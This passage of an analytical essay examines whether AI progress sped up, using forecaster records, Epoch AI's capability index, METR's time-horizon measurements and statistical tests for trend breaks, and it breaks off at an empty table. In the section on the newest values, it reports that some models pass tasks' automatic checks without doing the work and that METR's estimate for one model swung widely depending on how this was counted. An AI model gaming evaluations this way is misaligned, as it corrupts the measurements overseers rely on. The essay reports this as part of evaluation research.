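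That puts the experts off by almost five years, but the set had only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant about two, so the error amounts to three problems, which could be luck. But the institute had already found the same bias on three other benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reading. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

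Another group did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who predicted early on what the best scores would be at the end of 2025. Half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
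| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too optimistic on one and too cautious on the other two, and they greatly underestimated revenue. Most of the year's benchmark gains would not have surprised them much. Surprise depends on what a person expected, so surprise alone can't show that the pace has changed.

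The forecasters underestimated how fast test scores would rise. This is consistent with METR's first trial, in which developers overestimated how much AI was helping with their own work, because the two groups were judging different things. We can't tell from either mistake how much more firms produce with AI.

### How to run a fairer test

Anyone who wants to know whether a new model is better at their own work can borrow the methods of these studies:

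1. Collect about 40 tasks from past work before trying the new model, and write down what counts as success. Include some that the old model always gets right and some that it never does. Keep the tasks private, because published solutions can end up in a later model's training data.
2. Write down how many tasks the new model will solve. Without their written forecasts, the developers in METR's trial could not have seen how wrong they were.
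3. Give both models the same harness, instructions, budget and number of attempts. Test any new harness separately, with the old model too. Save the old model's answers in case the company withdraws it.
4. Have someone else remove the models' names and shuffle the answers before grading. Sumner used a related safeguard, in which separate copies of Claude reviewed each change to Bun without seeing the reasoning behind it.
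5. Count every attempt, including those that ran out of time or money. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 1 in only two of four attempts, so running each task several times gives a fairer picture.

Even a careful test of this size can detect only large differences. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, don't help show which is better. If the new model solves eight tasks that the old one failed and fails one that the old one solved, chance is an unlikely explanation, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. But if the split is five to two, equally good models would produce one at least that uneven about 45% of the time.

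An acceleration is much harder to detect, because comparing two gains requires at least three models. In the eight-to-one example, the new model's net gain is seven tasks, with a standard error of about three. If each model's score has its own independent error, the difference between two successive gains has a standard error of about five. Even if the next model gained 14 tasks in the same time, twice as many, the difference could easily be luck. To detect a change of pace, researchers need far more tasks and models than one person can test.

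## Did the broadest capability index speed up?

The best public score on the ECI has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before. The new pace has been roughly steady, so on this measure progress sped up before 2025, the year many people began to notice a change. The reliability of that finding depends on how the index combines dozens of unrelated tests into one score per model.

### One scale for models that never took the same test

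Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. Each model has a single ability value, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The steepness determines how quickly the score climbs as ability passes that point. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark is steep, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to answering most of them. If the questions range from easy to very hard, the same gain adds only a little to the score.

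Researchers can observe only the scores, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses whose predicted scores come closest to the real ones. This works as long as enough models have been tested on more than one benchmark. In the invented example below, models A and D were each tested on a different benchmark, and B and C were tested on both.

| Model | Score on benchmark X | Score on benchmark Y | Ability |
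|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| D | not tested | 88% | 3 |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can set X's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1. A, B and C score 50%, 73% and 88% on X, so their abilities are 0, 1 and 2. C scores 50% on Y, so Y's difficulty must equal C's ability, 2. B is one unit below that and scores 12%, so Y's steepness must be 2. D scores 88% on Y, which at that steepness puts it one unit above Y's difficulty, at 3. D is therefore three units better than A, and the formula predicts that A would have scored only 2% on Y.

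Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 real scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three scores or fewer. They used WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to set the zero and the unit of their scale. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. One unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points. The choice of anchors can't create a trend break, because it shifts or stretches the whole line equally.

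Scores on a hard benchmark give some idea of how much difference an ECI point makes. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 and solved 8% of the FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142.0 and solved 19%. At 15 points a year, the frontier rises by that 3.2-point difference in about eleven weeks.

### The bend in 2024

For its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI scored 149 models released since December 2021 and kept the 17 that had set a record score. It fitted two connected straight lines to those scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

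To see how much this depended on particular models, Epoch AI repeated the fit on 2,000 random resamplings of the data. The 90% interval was 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier pace and 13 to 18 for the later one. These ranges don't overlap, but the size and date of the change are much less certain. The later pace could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the bend could fall between March 2023 and August 2024. The bent line beat a single straight line in 80% to 90% of the resamplings, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised its extra flexibility.

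The pace before the bend is less well supported than the pace after it. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the bend, and four of those date from before 2023, when models were tested on few of the benchmarks in the index. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scores 104, but its interval runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 makes little difference to its conclusions. But without them, the only record-setting models before April 2024 are GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which score less than a point apart. The estimate of the slower pace would then depend on the one year in which no model clearly beat GPT-4.

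The April date is also hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning models caused the speed-up, since even the latest plausible date is three weeks before the first of them came out. This may be because the two fitted lines are required to meet. A continuous line cannot include a jump, so it can only approximate one by bending early. In a later edition, with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which rose by 14 points a year, and to other models, which rose by 6. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. The April date is therefore compatible with a one-off jump in September followed by a faster pace, which is also the pattern favoured by Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves.

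Ho and colleagues searched their own version of the data for a bend and also found one in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of the doubling they required to count it as an acceleration. They also tested the search's reliability on simulated data. When the simulated pace doubled, the search usually detected the change within two to three months. But when there was no acceleration, it still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time in the worst conditions. They recommend using the search to flag possible accelerations, which then need to be confirmed with other evidence.

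### The record since

The table compares some of the record-setting models with Epoch AI's line for reasoning models to check whether the pace has changed again.

| Release date | Model | ECI | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 152.4 |
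| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 165.3 (projected) |

The line is fitted to the 13 reasoning models that set a record up to June 2026, and none is much more than two points from it. GPT-6 Astra is a fairer test, because it came out two days after Epoch AI collected the data. The projection for its release date was 165.3, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Epoch AI later scored the model at 167, slightly above the line and well within the range.

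The record rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15 between o1-mini and GPT-5. Dividing at GPT-5 Pro instead gives about 13 points a year before and 18 after. GPT-5 Pro was released in October 2025, the month from which METR dates Anthropic's acceleration, but it is also the model furthest below the trend line, so starting from it makes all later progress look faster. The public index is consistent with a modest speed-up in late 2025, but not with a second doubling of the pace, which would have taken the trend to about 178 by the day GPT-6 Astra came out.

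The same line reaches 170 at the start of 2027, with a range of 166 to 176. A public model well above 176 by then would be hard to reconcile with the pace of the past two years.

### Was the 2024 break only OpenAI's?

The best score at any moment belongs to one company, so one company speeding up can speed up the whole frontier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that OpenAI did this when it roughly doubled its pace in 2024, overtook the others and then more or less was the frontier. On this account, Anthropic's pace did not change in 2024 but doubled similarly in late 2025, which let it catch up. Although both companies sped up, the frontier as a whole has not sped up twice.

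As a check, the table uses the September 2026 edition of the index to show how much each company's best score rose over the year to 31 August. It also shows the rise in the best score from any company except OpenAI.

| Year to 31 August | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Best model outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 8.9 |
| 2025 | 21.0 | 14.4 | 18.7 | 16.9 |
| 2026 | 11.7 | 18.0 | 11.3 | 15.6 |

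GPT-6 Astra, three days too late for the table, would raise OpenAI's last figure to 17.0.

OpenAI's change was by far the largest, partly because the company had hardly improved on GPT-4 in the 17 months after that model's release. OpenAI also made five of the six record-setting models from o1-mini to GPT-5, and Google made the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro. nostalgebraist is therefore right that OpenAI drove progress at the frontier in that period.

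The claim about Anthropic also has more support than the table suggests. A straight line from Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) rises by about 12 points a year. Every Anthropic record in between is within about two points of that line, so there is no sign of a break in 2024. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the pace was 22 points a year. So Anthropic's faster pace is visible in its public models, without the unreleased ones in the AECI.

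The 2024 speed-up still appears when we leave OpenAI out, though OpenAI made it sharper and probably earlier. The last column nearly doubles, from 8.9 to 16.9. Google, Anthropic and xAI contributed to that increase, and xAI's Grok 4 was the best model outside OpenAI in August 2025. Part of the increase may be noise, because the first figure depends on Claude Instant, a 2023 model whose interval is nine points wide. If we start from Claude 2 instead, the best model outside OpenAI gained about 11 points a year until Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and 16 a year from then until Grok 4.

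### What could bend the line falsely

Epoch AI keeps recalculating old scores, so past trends can change. Anthropic's pace between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 rose from about 16 points a year in the mid-2026 edition to 22 in the September edition, although neither model had changed. Fable 5 also moved from just below the top spot to first place.

Such revisions matter most for the newest models, which have been tested on fewer benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks are so new that hardly any model does well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, which may inflate the index scores of the few models that do well on them. An apparent acceleration in the last few months could therefore disappear in the next edition. The 2024 break is less likely to disappear, because the scores of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, o1-mini and o1 each changed by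 0.4 points or less between the December 2025 and September 2026 editions.

Many other faults of the index could not have produced a false break in 2024, because that would require a distortion that changed around then. For example, benchmarks contain wrong answers and unrealistic tasks, but if these were equally common throughout, they would make the line too high or too shallow without bending it.

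The arrival of new benchmarks that year is the best candidate. The formula allows for differences in steepness, but the fitting procedure penalises extreme values, which pulls the estimates closer together. Lewis estimates that the newer benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones with the penalty, and about twice as steep without it.

If two is correct and the index uses 1.5, the index overstates gains on the newer benchmarks by about a third. Correcting for that would reduce the speed-up from 1.85 to about 1.4. This calculation is crude because newer models also take some older benchmarks, and estimates made without the penalty can be unreliable. By this estimate, uneven steepness could account for about half of the acceleration.

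Epoch AI's rankings hardly changed when it added the older models for its December analysis, which gives some reassurance about the fit. The largest change was Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 97th to 102nd place. But a stable ranking doesn't show that the distances between models are right. Education researchers have long had this problem when they combine tests for different school years into one scale. Lewis notes that children's progress can seem to speed up or slow down as they get older, depending on the method. Those researchers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have taken only a minority of the tests.

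New benchmarks can also change which abilities the index measures. Suppose that models' coding ability rises by 20 points a year and their other abilities by 10. An index that gives the two equal weight rises by 15 points a year. If new benchmarks raise coding's weight to 80%, the index rises by 18 points a year, although neither ability is improving faster. Real models are also uneven across abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than their overall ability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models show the opposite pattern.

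Developers also train their models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. If they had always done this to the same degree, the line would be steeper than the growth in general ability but would not bend in 2024. But their use of RL on verifiable tasks grew at about that time. A break caused by this would reflect faster progress in mathematics and programming, but not in general ability.

Epoch AI accepts this limit. It says the index tracks a single underlying factor in AI progress, but that the factor is hard to interpret. Recalculating the index with a constant mix of subjects could separate the explanations. Epoch AI says it plans to let users choose their own benchmarks, which would make this easier. Keeping only the benchmarks from before 2024 would not work, because the best models have saturated many of them.

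## Did the length of tasks that AI can do grow faster?

The time horizon has also grown faster since 2024. METR estimated in early 2025 that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and has since estimated doubling times of three to four months for the period since 2024. The speed-up appears on both the original set of tasks and its replacement, but its size differs between them. By 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what either set could measure.

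### From human times to a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. If METR has no reliable measured time, it uses an expert's estimate.

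The 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* range from one second to about 30 hours. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, the model works out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another and writes a program to do it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

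Each model then attempts every task several times, six in recent evaluations. METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the ECI uses, to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount.

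Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points give a steepness of about 0.41, so the curve predicts that the model succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, but people often mistake it for the time a model can work by itself. METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

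### How fast it doubled

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks and re-tested 14 models on it. The new set has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The table gives the 50% horizons of five of the models in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
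| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR calculated the doubling time over three periods, each ending with Opus 4.5.

| Period | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
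| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the top row match partly because METR reused its old values for models from before 2023 instead of re-testing them. That row also understates the contrast because it includes the fast years. The forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimates that growth was about threefold a year before 2024, or one doubling roughly every 230 days, and has been about tenfold a year since then.

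All the values in both tables predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops the fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, so the correction makes little difference to a trend that covers six doublings.

### How much of the speed-up comes from the yardstick?

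METR replaced its tasks and its testing software at the same time. The new software had only a small effect, but the new tasks mattered more. On them, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, though the models themselves had not changed. A line drawn between the two models therefore implies that the horizon doubles every 148 days on the new tasks, compared with every 188 days on the original ones. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them, but it considers the new set better overall.

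The starting date affects the measured pace at least as much. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new tasks, so the horizon had grown by only half a doubling in the 14 months since GPT-4. It then doubled six times in the 18 months to Opus 4.5, or once every 93 days. Measured from GPT-4 instead, it doubled once every 151 days. As with the ECI, the slow year after GPT-4 makes the later pace look more unusual than it would against a longer history.

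People who looked at the original tasks in 2025 saw a smaller and later change. METR wrote in its first paper only that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". When METR left out tasks shorter than a minute and used only models from 2023 to early 2025, it found a growth rate within 11% of the long-run one. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by then, and concluded that progress had been somewhat but not much faster than before.

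A less visible weakness is that METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the human times for the rest. If those estimates are twice the true times for the long tasks but correct for the short ones, only five of the six doublings between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 are real, and the doubling time is 112 days instead of 93. If the estimates were too high by the same factor for tasks of every length, the trend would not change.

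A similar error may have affected METR's test of its method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems for which programmers had estimated completion times. The horizon grew even faster there than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that the estimates were too low for the easy problems, which would make the early models' horizons look too short and the later growth look too fast.

These errors could explain some of the speed-up, but they would have to be large and all in the same direction to explain all of it. Even on the original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 is little more than half the long-run figure.

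### Sixteen hours and beyond

The method needs tasks that the model fails. If the model succeeds on almost every task, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest ones, and one or two results can move the crossing point by many hours. This had begun to happen with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The estimate for that model was 12 hours, but the lower end of the interval, five hours, was about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5.

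Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what METR could reliably measure. METR added it to the chart on 8 May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because so few tasks were that long. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes a weekend of excitement about the result on social media, some of it from people who thought AI was "taking off". The result did show that Mythos Preview was better than most earlier models, but 16 hours is only about 0.4 of a doubling above 12. At the pace since 2024, such a gain takes about five weeks, and the two models came out two months apart. A horizon of at least 16 hours is therefore equally consistent with an unchanged pace and an acceleration.

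Cheating makes the newest values even less certain. Some models find ways to pass a task's automatic check without doing the work. METR uses software to search for such runs, and several people then review them and decide how to score them. In June 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating, and called none of these figures robust. They range from slightly below the estimate for Opus 4.6 to more than four doublings above it.

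METR published a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

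That is a doubling time of about 110 days, almost the same as on the original tasks since 2024 and longer than the 89 days from January. The figures are second-hand and come from different tasks, so they can't rule out a modest change, but they show no sign that the horizon of public models began doubling much faster in late 2025.

### Errors that move the whole line

Many objections to the chart concern the level of the line, not its slope. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be ten times too long. Correcting this would move the line down by 3.3 doublings but leave its doubling time the same. An error affects the measured speed-up only if it changes with the length of the task or the date of the model.

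Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unrealistic for us to learn much from the chart. A computer has to be able to score them, which leaves little room for judgment. They involve no other people or agents, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR itself listed these differences from real-world work. It also rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones.

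This is a strong objection to reading a two-hour horizon as the ability to do any two-hour job. It is a weaker objection to the trend, because performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. However, METR designed that comparison to detect only large differences, and its data end in early 2025. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, so the two rates may now differ.

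Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR replies that it hires skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The first paper used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. But the professionals were new to the code they worked on. When METR tested some of its own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained the code. If measured by the times of experts on familiar projects, a model's horizon may therefore be far shorter than the chart suggests.

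An 18-fold error is about four doublings, or some 16 months of progress at one doubling every four months. It would delay the date at which a model could match such an expert, but it wouldn't change the pace. The sample could distort the pace if its errors grew with task length, making growth look either slower or faster than it was. Only 286 of 558 attempts at one group of tasks succeeded, and METR averages only the times of successful attempts. If more people fail on long tasks, the average leaves out those who would have needed longest, and the chart understates growth. The chart would overstate growth if newcomers lose more time on long tasks than on short ones.

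In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a more basic objection, developed with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects the time people take on them as a measure of how difficult they are for a machine. METR answers that human time strongly predicts whether models succeed. But it is an incomplete guide. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

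### Does the 80% horizon show the same change?

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a chart based on a 50% success rate does not address it. He adds that even if Mythos Preview had exhausted the test at 50%, there is still plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%.

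METR replies that the 80% horizon has followed a similar trend to the 50% horizon, at about a fifth of the length, and that it expects the same at higher success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could make the estimate unreliable. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve that far gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but this is too far from most of the data to mean much.

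Over shorter periods, though, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at different rates. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists 80% horizons of 20 minutes for o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5 on the original tasks, and Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes. From April to November 2025, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by about a third. Opus 4.5's success rate fell more slowly with task length than its predecessors' did, so most of its gain was on long tasks that it completed some of the time.

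The 80% horizon then caught up. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart puts Mythos Preview at four hours. That is 12 times o3's figure from a year earlier, so the horizon doubled every 99 days. Part of the increase comes from the change of tasks. If the new tasks raised o3's 80% horizon by 29%, as they did its 50% horizon, the doubling time becomes 111 days. Both figures are far below seven months, and four hours is well within the range METR can measure. The 80% horizon therefore supports a speed-up, but a later and less even one than the 50% chart suggests.

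### Other kinds of work

Marcus also points out that the chart covers only software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated time horizons on nine other benchmarks, including tests of self-driving and of operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth, but the horizons themselves differed widely, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The data for many of these benchmarks were less robust than for METR's own tasks, and the series are too short to show whether growth sped up in 2024.

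The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can do. Its estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 8 months to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026), and two newer models then exceeded both trends. This is useful evidence of faster growth because a different organisation chose the tasks. But the results from those two models could be a one-off jump, and computers can check hacking tasks as easily as code, so the finding may not extend to work that is harder to check.

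Models do much worse where success depends on judgment. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure ability at one date, so they don't show how fast it is improving.

Using figures from inside AI companies, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam also argues that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than expected from the chart.

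OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough check. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. If we place each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and draw METR's curve through each month's two points, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, slower than on METR's tasks but faster than the old seven-month trend. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes.

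The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The mix of work may also have changed. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers hand over more of the harder work as agents improve, the average success rate rises more slowly than the agents' ability. Even so, this is the only objection here that applies directly to the pace, and it suggests that reliable performance on real research has improved more slowly than the chart indicates.

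## How can a trend break be tested?

A line with a bend always fits a set of data points at least as well as a straight one, because the bend can be adjusted to match them. A better fit is therefore not enough to show that the pace changed. The improvement has to be larger than chance would produce, and the bent line should also predict later models better than the straight one does.

### One line or two

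The usual starting point is a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *y* is the score, *t* is the date and *b* is the pace. A computer picks the *a* and *b* that make the sum of the squared misses (the vertical gaps between the points and the line) as small as possible. It then fits a second line whose pace changes by *d* at some date *c*:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *d* × max(0, *t* − *c*)

The last term is zero before *c* and grows steadily after it. Epoch AI used this method to date the ECI's bend to April 2024. Its published figures imply that adding the bend cut the sum of squared misses for the 17 records from about 237 to 138, and the typical miss from 3.7 points to 2.8.

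Two standard scores charge a model for its extra freedom. With *S* for the sum of squared misses, *n* for the number of data points and *k* for the number of parameters (the quantities the computer can adjust), they are:

AIC = *n* ln(*S*/*n*) + 2*k*

BIC = *n* ln(*S*/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

Lower is better on both the AIC and the BIC. The bent line has four parameters and the straight line has two. The bent line fits more closely, which lowers the first term of each score by about 9, but its two extra parameters add 4 to the AIC and almost 6 to the BIC. Its AIC is therefore 5.2 lower than the straight line's, and its BIC is 3.4 lower.

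Epoch AI converts the BIC result into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so the data are 5.7 times as probable under a bend as under a straight line. This is moderate evidence. Someone who initially thought a steady pace was four times as likely as a bend would end up about 59% confident in the bend. Epoch AI did not compare the bend with a smoothly steepening curve until its next study.

### The price of choosing the date afterwards

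The AIC and BIC treat the break date as one more parameter, but Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates and kept the one that fit best. Even a series with a steady trend has stretches that look like a bend just by chance, and a search over that many dates will find them.

Economists faced this problem in the 1980s, when some argued that the growth trend of the American economy had broken after the war, perhaps with the oil shock of 1973. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, generated 1,000 artificial series that resembled American output from 1948 to 1987 but had no break. He tested every possible break date in each series with the F statistic, which measures how much a break improves the fit.

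The textbook threshold for F, 3.1, is meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time. When Christiano took the largest F in each series, he needed a threshold of 10.2 to keep false alarms at 5%. With the textbook threshold, he could find a "significant" break in almost every series. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, and more than 40% of the artificial series had a larger one.

Christiano's warning also applies to anyone who sees a bend in a chart and then tests that date, because they have already searched for the break by eye.

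The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, is valid when the date comes from outside the data. It uses the same statistic:

F = [(*S*₁ − *S*₂) / *q*] / [*S*₂ / (*n* − *m*)]

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums of squared misses without and with the break, *q* is the number of coefficients that change at the break, and *m* is the total number of coefficients. Only the pace changes at the ECI's bend, so *q* = 1, and *m* = 3. This gives F = (237 − 138) / (138 / 14), or about 10, which is far above 4.6, the 5% threshold that would apply if Epoch AI had fixed the date in advance.

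When the date of a break is unknown, a test can use the largest F over all possible dates, as Richard Quandt suggested. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how large that F must be to be statistically significant. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts such tests among three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years. In large samples, searching for the date of a change in one coefficient raises the threshold from 3.8 to about 8.7 at the 5% level, and from 6.6 to 12.2 at the 1% level. The ECI's F of 10 exceeds the new 5% threshold but not the 1% threshold. These thresholds are only a rough guide here, because Andrews derived them for long series without a trend.

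Short series, such as Epoch AI's 17 data points, need even more caution. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, applies the test to a much longer series, about 200 quarters of American economic growth. By Andrews's thresholds, a break as strong as the one Hansen finds would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. When Hansen simulates the threshold for this series instead, the figure rises to about 11%, and the break is no longer significant.

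Even when a break is real, its date can be hard to determine. Hansen recommends plotting the squared errors against every possible break date. A sharp V shape suggests a strong single break, while a flat bottom suggests a weak break or none. For American growth, one method puts the break between 1979 and 1982, while another allows any date from 1981 to 2011.

The Andrews test is also poor at finding recent breaks. Hansen recommends leaving out the first and last 15% of possible dates, because a line fitted to a handful of points can have almost any slope. With the 18 ECI records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, this means the test can't consider a break after February 2026.

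### Seventeen records are fewer than 17 pieces of evidence

All these tests give overconfident results if neighbouring data points share errors, as AI records do. Some records come from closely related models, such as o3 and o3-pro or GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The ECI also estimates all its scores together, so a mistake about one benchmark's difficulty affects the score of every model tested on it.

Counting only record scores causes a further problem, because a lucky high score stays in the data while the ordinary scores that follow it drop out. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, which was 1.7 points above Epoch AI's trend line. For the next 15 weeks, a model had to beat that score to count as a record. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8 and was left out, though including it would have pulled the line down.

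Shared errors can change the test's result. If each record's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 17 records contain about as much information as six independent ones. The ECI's F would then fall from 10 to a little over 3, which is too low to pass the test even for a date fixed in advance. Epoch AI's resampling has the same weakness, because it draws the records one by one as if they were independent.

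### Four paces from one set of records

The next table divides the ECI's history at four well-known models, using scores from the September 2026 edition and Epoch AI's later score for GPT-6 Astra.

| Period | Gain in points | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
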